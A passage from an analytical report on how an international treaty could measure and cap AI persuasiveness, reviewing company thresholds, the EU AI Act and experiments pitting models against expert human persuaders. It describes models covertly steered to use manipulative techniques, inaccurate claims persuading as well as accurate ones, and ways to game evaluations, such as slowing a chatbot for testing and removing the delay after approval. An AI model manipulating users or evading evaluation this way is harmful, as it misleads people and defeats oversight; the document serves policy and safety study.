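The companies assess their own products. Shanghai AI Laboratory classified other companies' models, so it had less reason to be lenient, but it had no power to stop a release. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, an outside authority makes the assessment and violations have real consequences, but the authority has to look for a harmful decision rather than a level of capability. A treaty limit would have to measure capability, as the Shanghai report does, and be enforceable, as the AI Act is.

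### How two honest testers could disagree

Suppose two careful testers, neither of whom wants to help the developer, run the conversation experiment described earlier on the same model and both find an effect of 8 percentage points. For nearly every one of these thresholds, they could still disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

OpenAI's old scale left such a wide gap between medium and high that two testers could rate the same model differently. Suppose a conversation with a randomly chosen person shifts opinion by 3 points, one with a professional canvasser shifts it by 6, and one with the model shifts it by more than 6. The model then exceeds the description of medium. One tester might still rate it medium because nobody has shown that it equals a national political leader. Another might rate it high, thinking that a system able to out-argue a professional in millions of conversations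 at once would affect an election at least as much as such a leader. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release the model at once if it was rated medium, but would have to add safeguards first if it was rated high.

More data would not settle this, because the level combines the effect per person with the size of the audience, and testers have no rule for separating them. A country-wide change agent is influential partly because people know and trust the name and newspapers print the person's statements. Testing that person in an anonymous chat would measure the arguments without the fame, while revealing the name would bring the person's reputation into the comparison with the model.

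The critical level has a different problem, because testers could disagree about whether a result meets it. Suppose the model persuades 90% of participants to give $5 of their own money to a charity. It is unclear whether 90% counts as "almost anyone" and whether these people acted against their natural interest. One tester could say they did, because they are poorer, while another could say that people have an interest in being generous and that many donors would be glad they gave. A bigger donation would make the case clearer, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that tries to persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

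Testers applying Google's level might first disagree about the baseline. Suppose that, compared with a conversation about cooking, an ordinary leaflet shifts opinion by 5 points and the model shifts it by 8. Compared with the leaflet, the model's effect is only 3 points. Google's word "additional" suggests using the smaller figure, since leaflets existed before generative AI. But a tester might object that no campaign could have given every voter a well-written leaflet on exactly the right subject, so the fair comparison is with whatever a campaign could have afforded.

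Even if two evaluators agreed on an effect of 3 points per person, they would still have to estimate the harm. One might assume that a small group of fraudsters reaches 100,000 people, for a total effect of 300,000 person-points, while the other assumes that a government reaches 10 million people, for a total of 30 million. Whether the harm is severe may depend entirely on who is assumed to use the system and how many people they reach, and the experiment provides no evidence about either.

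Whether a model crosses the 60% line depends on what counts as a significant shift. Suppose 100 people talk to the model, 64 of them move at least 5 points in the intended direction, and 45 move at least 10. If the cut-off is 5 points, the success rate is 64% and the model is in the yellow zone. If it is 10, the rate is 45% and the model is in the green zone. The testers would also have to agree on how to account for a control group. If 15 out of 100 people in that group move at least 5 points after chatting about cooking, only about 49 of the 64 shifts can be attributed to the model's persuasion, which puts the rate back below 60%.

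Article 5 raises the question of whether an AI system changed a particular person's decision, which experiments can't answer. Suppose a lender's chatbot invents a deadline and pushes customers towards an expensive loan. In a trial, 30% of the customers who talk to it take the loan, compared with 20% of those who see a plain description. Assuming the chatbot put nobody off, it seems to have changed the decision of about one borrower in three. But nobody can tell which borrowers those were, because each would have to be observed both with and without the chatbot. Investigators might disagree about whether the overall increase is enough to show a breach or whether they need proof that a particular person would have refused the loan.

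In April 2025, OpenAI's recent models were at medium on its own scale, which allowed the company to release them. In July, Shanghai AI Laboratory put most of the 18 models it assessed, two of which were OpenAI's, in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The same model could deserve both labels, because medium describes the kind of human it resembles and yellow reflects how often it succeeds.

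## "More persuasive than human experts" as the line

A comparison with human experts would spare treaty drafters from picking a number. The Global Call's example prohibition relies on such a comparison, and it is easy to defend in public, since societies already live with skilled human persuaders and might reasonably worry about anything more persuasive. It also looks easy to test by having an AI system and some experts try to persuade similar people, then comparing how many minds each changes. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose work was supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

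### The contest

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments, which included 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy. The people to be persuaded came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and earned about £12 an hour. Software randomly assigned each of them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI discussing a neutral subject. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers averaged ratings on three 0–100 scales.

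The AI persuaders across the four experiments were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the policy questions, the researchers prompted every model to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

Some of the human persuaders were ordinary Prolific users, and others had advanced through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had world championship experience and held about five practice conversations each before the first experiment. For the second, debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. For the third, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour and sent them the issues a week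 ahead. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career. The experts also competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

AI was reliably more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

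In the first two experiments, AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. In the third, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5), and the interval for AI's lead over them was 4.3 to 7.5 points. Dropout rates differed between groups in the first two experiments, but AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

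The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, or had an unrelated control conversation, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group (1.5 to 11.6), while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Still, it is easy to give away a pound received a few minutes earlier, and the researchers describe the stakes as low.

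AI's lead over people used to be less clear. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either each other or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with laypeople who were paid to steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. Quiz-takers chose the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's advantage was largest when it argued for wrong answers, but its influence faded during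 the quiz, while the humans' did not. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average.

### Why the AI won

The AI wrote much more than the people did. Its average message had 294 words and arrived within a second, while an elite debater took about a minute and a half to send 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable factual claims in a typical conversation with the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between human and AI persuaders.

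The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations, they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

To test their explanation, the researchers slowed the AI's replies in the second experiment to match the elite debaters' pace and told it to write messages as short as theirs. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the overall average matched the debaters'. The slowed AI wrote 55 words per message after a delay of 92 seconds, and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation. The restrictions reduced its persuasive effect by the 4.2 points mentioned earlier. The coached debaters were 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI, so they practically tied with the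 slowed AI.

This is good evidence that speed and length matter, because the researchers assigned people to the fast or slow AI at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because short, slow messages also give readers more time to think of objections, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same. The participants' ratings offer some support for the claims explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only about half as much. Liu, Salvi and colleagues had suggested that their AI outperformed people by sounding more certain, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer words expressing certainty than the humans did.

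Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasive effect about as strongly as accurate ones, and just as strongly with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A limit set at the persuasiveness of human experts would therefore treat accurate and inaccurate models alike, and the audience could not be relied on to notice the difference.

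### One model, two verdicts

A treaty that banned any system more persuasive than a coached debater would ban the fast AI and, given the tie, probably allow the slow one. Yet the two had the same weights and differed only in the instruction about length and the delay before each reply, both of which an operator can change in minutes. A developer could submit a slow chatbot for testing and remove the delay after approval.

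Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, which presents Hackenburg's research, calls the slowdown "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". For products used by the public, that seems right. A regulator could check compliance with a stopwatch and a word count, without volunteers or access to the weights. The rule would be a serious burden if it applied to everything, because someone who needs help with a tax form doesn't want to wait a minute and a half for 55 words. It would make more sense for campaign chatbots. But a slow interface does not make the model less capable, so under a limit on persuasive capability, every system would have to be tested at its fastest.

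The humans' results also depended on the interface. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser at work might have a file of prepared answers and paste in whichever one fits. If persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of claims, such a file could narrow AI's lead considerably. A treaty's reference protocol, the fixed test procedure that every party would use, would have to specify whether the experts may use such a file or get help from AI. Many professional persuaders presumably will use AI, and an expert with its help might match the system under test.

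### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments re-rated their positions, between 5 and 10 months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead was down to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

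The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as participants just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The timing of a test also matters. If the treaty prohibited systems that beat experts by 3 points or more, AI would be over the limit on the day of the conversation and under it ten months later. Neither date is obviously the right one. A campaign that contacts voters the evening before an election needs the effect to last only until the polls close, while a government trying to turn a foreign public against an alliance needs it to last for years.

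The follow-up measured the lasting effect of very limited contact, often a single conversation about an issue. Many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect at 13 points, increase it, or weaken it as people tire of them. Claude's influence declined over the course of a ten-question quiz, which hints that the effect would weaken, but those quiz-takers had a particular reason to grow suspicious because about half of Claude's advice was wrong.

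### Which experts, and how much better?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, calls on developers who compare a model with "experts" to state what those people are experts in. For persuasion, the choice of experts would affect which developers break the law. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points and the elite debaters by roughly 9, estimated by subtracting AI's lead over the debaters from its average effect. A model with the 8-point effect from the earlier example would be more persuasive than the canvassers but less persuasive than the debaters.

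Job titles are an unreliable guide to persuasive skill. AI's lead over the professional canvassers was about as large as its lead over amateurs who had won an online tournament. The canvassers took part in a different experiment, so a difference of a point or so between the groups means little, but they were clearly not far ahead of the amateurs, even after a career of 10,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

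*STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for a justification if the human score isn't an average. Treaty drafters might well prefer the best human to the average expert, because "superhuman" suggests something that no person can do. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI. They also estimated that underlying ability varied little among persuaders in the same group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. On that estimate, even a debater three standard deviations above the average would be only 2.1 points above it, less than half of AI's lead. But the estimate comes from a few hundred people, and the treaty would have to account for the one person in a million who can persuade almost anyone.

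Finding that person would be harder than it sounds. Each elite debater held about 18 conversations. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error of one debater's average effect is about

20 / √18 ≈ 4.7 points.

Even if all 56 debaters were equally good, luck alone would make the top scorer look about 11 points better than the average. A treaty that used the highest human score would thus set its limit mostly by chance. Measuring one person's effect to within a point would take about 1,540 conversations, or some 360 hours of typing. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of comparisons between people and language software, recommends training and motivating the humans properly and publishing individual results, so that readers can see the gap between best and worst. These steps would improve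 a study, but they wouldn't solve the problem of chance in picking the top scorer.

The limit would also have to specify how large a lead counts. If any lead is enough, AI has beaten the canvassers beyond reasonable doubt, since the whole confidence interval is above zero. If the limit is a lead of 5 points, the estimate of 5.9 is over it, but the interval starts at 4.3, and lawyers would have to decide how to treat the uncertainty. The same questions would arise for each model separately. The leads in the table are averages over several models, so they don't prove that each of them beat the experts.

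### Speech, friends and people who hang up

All of these conversations were typed, which probably gave the AI an advantage. The elite debaters produced roughly 34 words a minute, including thinking time, whereas people can easily speak more than 100. An AI system can't speak much faster than that and still be understood, so its advantage in how many words it can produce should shrink in spoken conversation.

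The little evidence on speech is old or indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an experiment on Americans' party preferences in which a spoken conversation with the model had 65% of the effect of a conversation with another person. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people took part in an experiment on spoken conversation about feminism. GPT-4o shifted their opinions towards whichever side the researchers had assigned it, though they never told it to persuade anyone. The experiment had no human persuaders for comparison, and the paper describes evidence comparing voice systems with people as sparse. A current model might well be more persuasive than a debater in speech, but nobody seems to have tested this.

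Hackenburg and colleagues also paired people with strangers, and their contest did not measure existing trust in either a person or a chatbot. A doctor writing to a patient, or a friend writing to a friend, starts with trust that an anonymous debater lacks. But some people have been talking to the same chatbot for a year and may trust it more than they would trust a canvasser at the door.

Experiments also leave out people who would never have agreed to take part. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because volunteers have agreed to read long messages, and that this is why AI persuasion has had so little visible effect on elections. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic firm says it sent more than 3 million text messages during the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its chatbots.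 That is a little over one conversation per 100 messages. If each conversation had moved the voter by 13.9 points, the average effect would still be only about 0.16 points per message sent. Many people turn human canvassers away too, but getting a stranger to stop and listen is a large part of their job, and an experiment in which everyone has already agreed to talk cannot measure how good they are at it.

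*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had not volunteered and had real money at stake. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, by 12% of the overdue amount. On the first call they answered, borrowers who talked to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suggest that a promise to a machine may not feel binding. The AI callers dated from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could collect, but it does suggest that being human may itself be an advantage when the persuader is asking for a sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues' design removed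 most of that advantage by leaving people to guess whom they were talking to.

### Has AI already crossed the line?

AI systems are already more persuasive than human experts in typed conversations with willing strangers. Commercial models outperformed every group of experts the researchers tested, both at changing opinions and at getting small donations. The gaps in the evidence would not help a developer much under the treaty clause described at the start, because that clause limits persuasive capability. A model that exceeds the limit in one setup violates the clause, even if it would lose to a human debater on the telephone. The developer would be in compliance only if the treaty specified speech or another medium in which AI has not yet outperformed experts.

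The 13.9-point result is also a minimum, because someone who kept improving the prompts and post-training would probably get a larger effect from the same models. Beckwith reports in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that prompts and post-training influence a chatbot's persuasiveness more than its size does.

So a ban at expert level would require companies to withdraw models that people already use for homework and programming, and governments are unlikely to agree to that. It is also doubtful that they should, because a chatbot does not become obviously dangerous when it overtakes a human debater, and the size of its audience can matter more than its skill.

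Drafters could instead prohibit systems that are at least twice as persuasive as a professional. AI was just under this limit for opinions in the third experiment, where it moved people by about 12.8 points, 1.9 times as much as the canvassers did. It was well over the limit for donations, at 3.2 times. A ratio is also unreliable when the human effect is close to zero, as it was after ten months, because almost any AI effect is then many times larger.

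A fixed number, such as 20 points under the reference protocol, would avoid both problems. Experts could still take part in the tests as a check on the audience. If a panel of debaters who usually achieve 9 points managed only 4, the testers would know they had recruited unusually stubborn people or picked unusually hard subjects. At £140 an hour, 1,000 conversations with professionals would cost about £33,000 in wages, not counting the time they spend waiting for partners.

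But 20 points on the same 14-minute test would not necessarily capture what people fear. A model might reach it by packing 60 claims into a conversation instead of 37, and most of the effect might disappear within a year. A higher line would be easier to justify if it were based on changes that last, sacrifices larger than a pound, and the combined effect of many conversations. Testers could measure the last two before release, as far as an ethics committee allowed. Measuring lasting change takes months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, so a treaty would have to rely on predicting it from the immediate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that about 14% of that effect survives, but the figure comes from models prompted to persuade with information, and it might be very different for a model that persuaded by building a friendship.

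## How results change with audience, subject, prompt and training

Experiments show that a model's persuasiveness varies with the subject and the prompt, which makes a limit of 20 points under a reference protocol harder to apply. One model strongly influenced how people would invest money but influenced their choice of dietary supplement only slightly more than a few written cards did, and sometimes less. Another went from the second most persuasive of four models to the least when researchers changed the prompt.

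### One model, three subjects, three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the US, the UK and India). In all, 10,101 people took part.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. On public policy, they rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In two, Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal. In one of these, called explicit steering, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques described earlier. In the other, called non-explicit steering, they instructed it not to deceive. Instead of talking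 to Gemini, the third group read information cards that favoured one side.

This control group is stricter than one that chats about cooking, because its members had also seen arguments for one side. The comparison therefore measures only what a conversation with Gemini added to those arguments.

The researchers counted how many people crossed a threshold instead of averaging the shifts. A belief counted as flipped if someone ended up on the other side of 50, in the direction the AI or the cards were meant to move them. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could also back their choice with their own bonus money, by donating some of it to a campaign group, staking it on their investment strategy or giving it up for a trial supply of the supplement.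 The groups, funds and supplements did not exist. The table shows the share of people with each outcome, all countries combined.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: money committed | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
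| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: money committed | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: money committed | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues compare conditions by their odds, the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief under explicit steering and 328 did not. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is therefore

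(316 ÷ 328) / (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.8.

The same ratio is about 1.5 for public policy and 1.04 for health (1 would mean no difference). People were harder to persuade to commit money than to change their opinions. Gemini clearly increased the number of people who committed any money only in finance. On public policy, it persuaded more people to sign a petition (about 40% under explicit steering, compared with 34% after the cards), but the small rise in donors could have been due to chance.

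Part of the gap between subjects arises because the health cards worked much better than the finance cards, which left Gemini less to add on health. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Gemini also seems to have performed worse on health, where participants rated it less knowledgeable and more repetitive. The researchers think its safeguards on health topics may be the reason.

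King points out that AI was least effective on health, but neither explanation is very reassuring. One is that the cards were convincing, which would lower the model's score without making the model any less persuasive. The other is that safeguards held the model back, but an owner of the weights may be able to remove them.

Results also differed by country for all four outcomes on all three subjects. The fourth outcome was a non-monetary commitment, such as signing the petition or asking to see an adviser. India stood out most. Of its 24 comparisons with the UK and the US, 22 were statistically significant, compared with 5 of the 12 between those two countries. Indian participants were more likely to make both monetary and non-monetary commitments on policy and health, even though they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

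The country comparisons don't establish that Gemini is more persuasive in India, because they combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards. They measure how common each outcome was, not how much of it Gemini caused. The researchers also adapted the materials, giving Indian participants different policies and funds. A government worried about its own voters would need to know the effect relative to a control group in its own country, on subjects people there argue about.

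Manipulative techniques did not consistently predict success. On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies that contained such a technique, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Across all subjects, explicit steering did significantly better in only 3 of 12 comparisons. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt tended to be less successful than others, while those in which it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media tended to be more successful. These are only correlations. Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

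### Elections, and averages across studies

People may be harder to persuade about a famous politician than about an unfamiliar investment fund. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Scientific American quotes a comment that the movement towards the chatbot's candidate was a couple of points and "not a huge effect".

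AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues ran the experiment on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the chatbots persuaded voters in all three countries, mainly with relevant facts and evidence. The American effect is well below the effect of about 9 points that chatbots typically had on British policy questions in a larger study described below. The countries, conversations and models also differed, so the subject probably explains only some of the gap.

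*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), mentioned earlier, statistically combines 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. It found AI and humans about equally persuasive. AI's average lead was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, that lead is 0.4 points.

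Results vary widely between the studies behind this average. An estimated 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, a share known as I². An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included 8 studies and put I² at 65%, so the estimate depends on which studies are included. The latest meta-analysis, in *AutoSynthesis* (2026), was produced by an AI system that automates the whole process. It found a somewhat larger lead for AI, 0.14 standard deviations, and an I² of 88%. All these figures describe AI's lead over humans, so some of the variation comes from how persuasive the humans were.

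Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation. They detected no effect from the model, the subject or the format (a conversation or a single message) when each was considered alone. Together, these factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but the analysis fitted five factors to only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The researchers' search for studies ended in May 2025, so it misses the models that later outperformed the debaters and canvassers.

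### What the operator can change

An inspector who tests one model on the same audience and subjects could still get different results, because whoever runs the model can change how it argues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the separate effects of several such changes. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

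| Change | Added effect (percentage points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to argue with information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model personal details about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row concerns scale. The researchers measured it by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's first round of training. The figure is the average trend across models, from very small ones to the largest of early 2025.

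The researchers tried two post-training methods on two open models, whose weights anyone can download. In the first, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This made no detectable difference. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

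The second method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train. The researchers conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

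Llama wrote the replies, but a version of the much larger GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, chose between them. A small group would need a similar model to get the same effect. The result still poses a problem for treaty drafters, because the method leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged. An inspector who tested Llama alone would find an effect of 6 points, while the complete system has an effect of 9. The treaty would have to limit whole systems, or count a second model that picks replies as part of the setup.

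Ordinary product updates can increase persuasiveness more than large increases in compute. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with one from March 2025. The two were of equal scale and differed only in OpenAI's post-training, but the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the trend in the table, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points. The share of claims rated accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version.

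The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts. The simplest was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others added a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Appealing to moral values did worse than adding no strategy, as did deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the other person's views. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a large Llama model to fabricate information increased its false claims without making it detectably more persuasive.

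In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) later tried the same information prompt on newer models and got a different result. They had four models argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the US federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. The table shows how many more people per hundred ended up agreeing with the chatbot than in a control group.

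| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

The gains for the other three models could be chance, but GPT-4.1's drop is too large to be. A second experiment used newer models, including GPT-5. Across both experiments, the information prompt helped Claude and Grok but hurt the GPT models. It isn't clear why, but the best prompt for one developer's model may be a poor one for another's.

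Results also varied by subject. The four models together won over 20.3 people per hundred on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The choice of measure could also change the models' ranking. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 won over more people than GPT-4.1 but came last when Chen and colleagues used the full five-point agreement scale.

Personalisation, a common concern about AI persuasion, made little difference in tests by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They tried giving models people's initial opinions and reasons, training models on personal data, and choosing replies to suit the individual, but no method increased persuasion by more than a point. Other researchers have found larger benefits from fitting messages to a person's psychological profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because researchers define personalisation differently.

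Combining these changes can make AI more persuasive still. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive from their combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical combination. Among participants who had disagreed with the position beforehand, the average effect was 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the AI's claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

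### Cheaper substitutes for human trials

Testing models this way takes months and thousands of volunteers, so developers and inspectors have good reason to look for a faster method that needs fewer people. They could have language models play the people being persuaded, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini with both simulated and real participants. With simulated participants, 64.5% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering, and 22.3% did under non-explicit steering. With real people, the rates were 30.3% and 8.8%. The simulation put the two conditions in the right order but more than doubled the rates. Simulation could therefore be good enough for deciding which of two prompts is more worrying, but it would be a poor basis for a numerical limit.

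The comparison covers only what Gemini wrote. It is harder to establish whether simulated participants change their minds as much as real people do. The researchers' instructions set how much each simulated participant knew and how strongly it resisted, and some were told to accept advice readily while others were told to challenge it. A tester who used them to measure persuasion would partly be measuring those instructions. To choose realistic ones, the tester would need data from real people on the same kind of subject. One clear advantage of simulation is that researchers can make the persuading model behave worse than an ethics committee would allow with volunteers.

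Automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that software can score, are cheaper still. DarkBench, for example, tests for flattery and tricks that keep users engaged, while PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Such tests can show what a model will write, but a score for the text alone cannot show whether a reader would change their mind.

The number of factual claims in a conversation is a better predictor of persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the conditions in their experiments, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with an increase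 of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect.

Software could therefore count the claims in a few hundred transcripts and flag a model for a full human trial. It could not replace the trial, because a developer who knew the rule could train the model to make fewer claims and persuade in some other way. A companion chatbot that relied on affection might make hardly any claims. The link between claims and persuasiveness may also vary between models, since GPT-4.1 became less persuasive when instructed to use information.

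Training compute is the easiest proxy for persuasiveness to use, because it doesn't require any conversations with the model. It works fairly well when everything else is equal. Among open models given the same post-training, each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among models with companies' own post-training, the increase was only 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.9), so compute was almost no help in predicting which was more persuasive.

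A treaty that limited training compute could ban less persuasive models and allow a more persuasive one. On the rough estimates available, a ban on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have covered GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶) and Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) but not GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵). Yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3.

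A lower limit would not solve the problem. The system that picked Llama's replies added about 3 points to its effect. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, getting the same gain from scale would take about

10^(3 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 77

times the compute. A limit that allowed for such gains would have to be so low that it banned many harmless models. Compute might still help inspectors decide which models to test first.

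### What a reference protocol would have to fix

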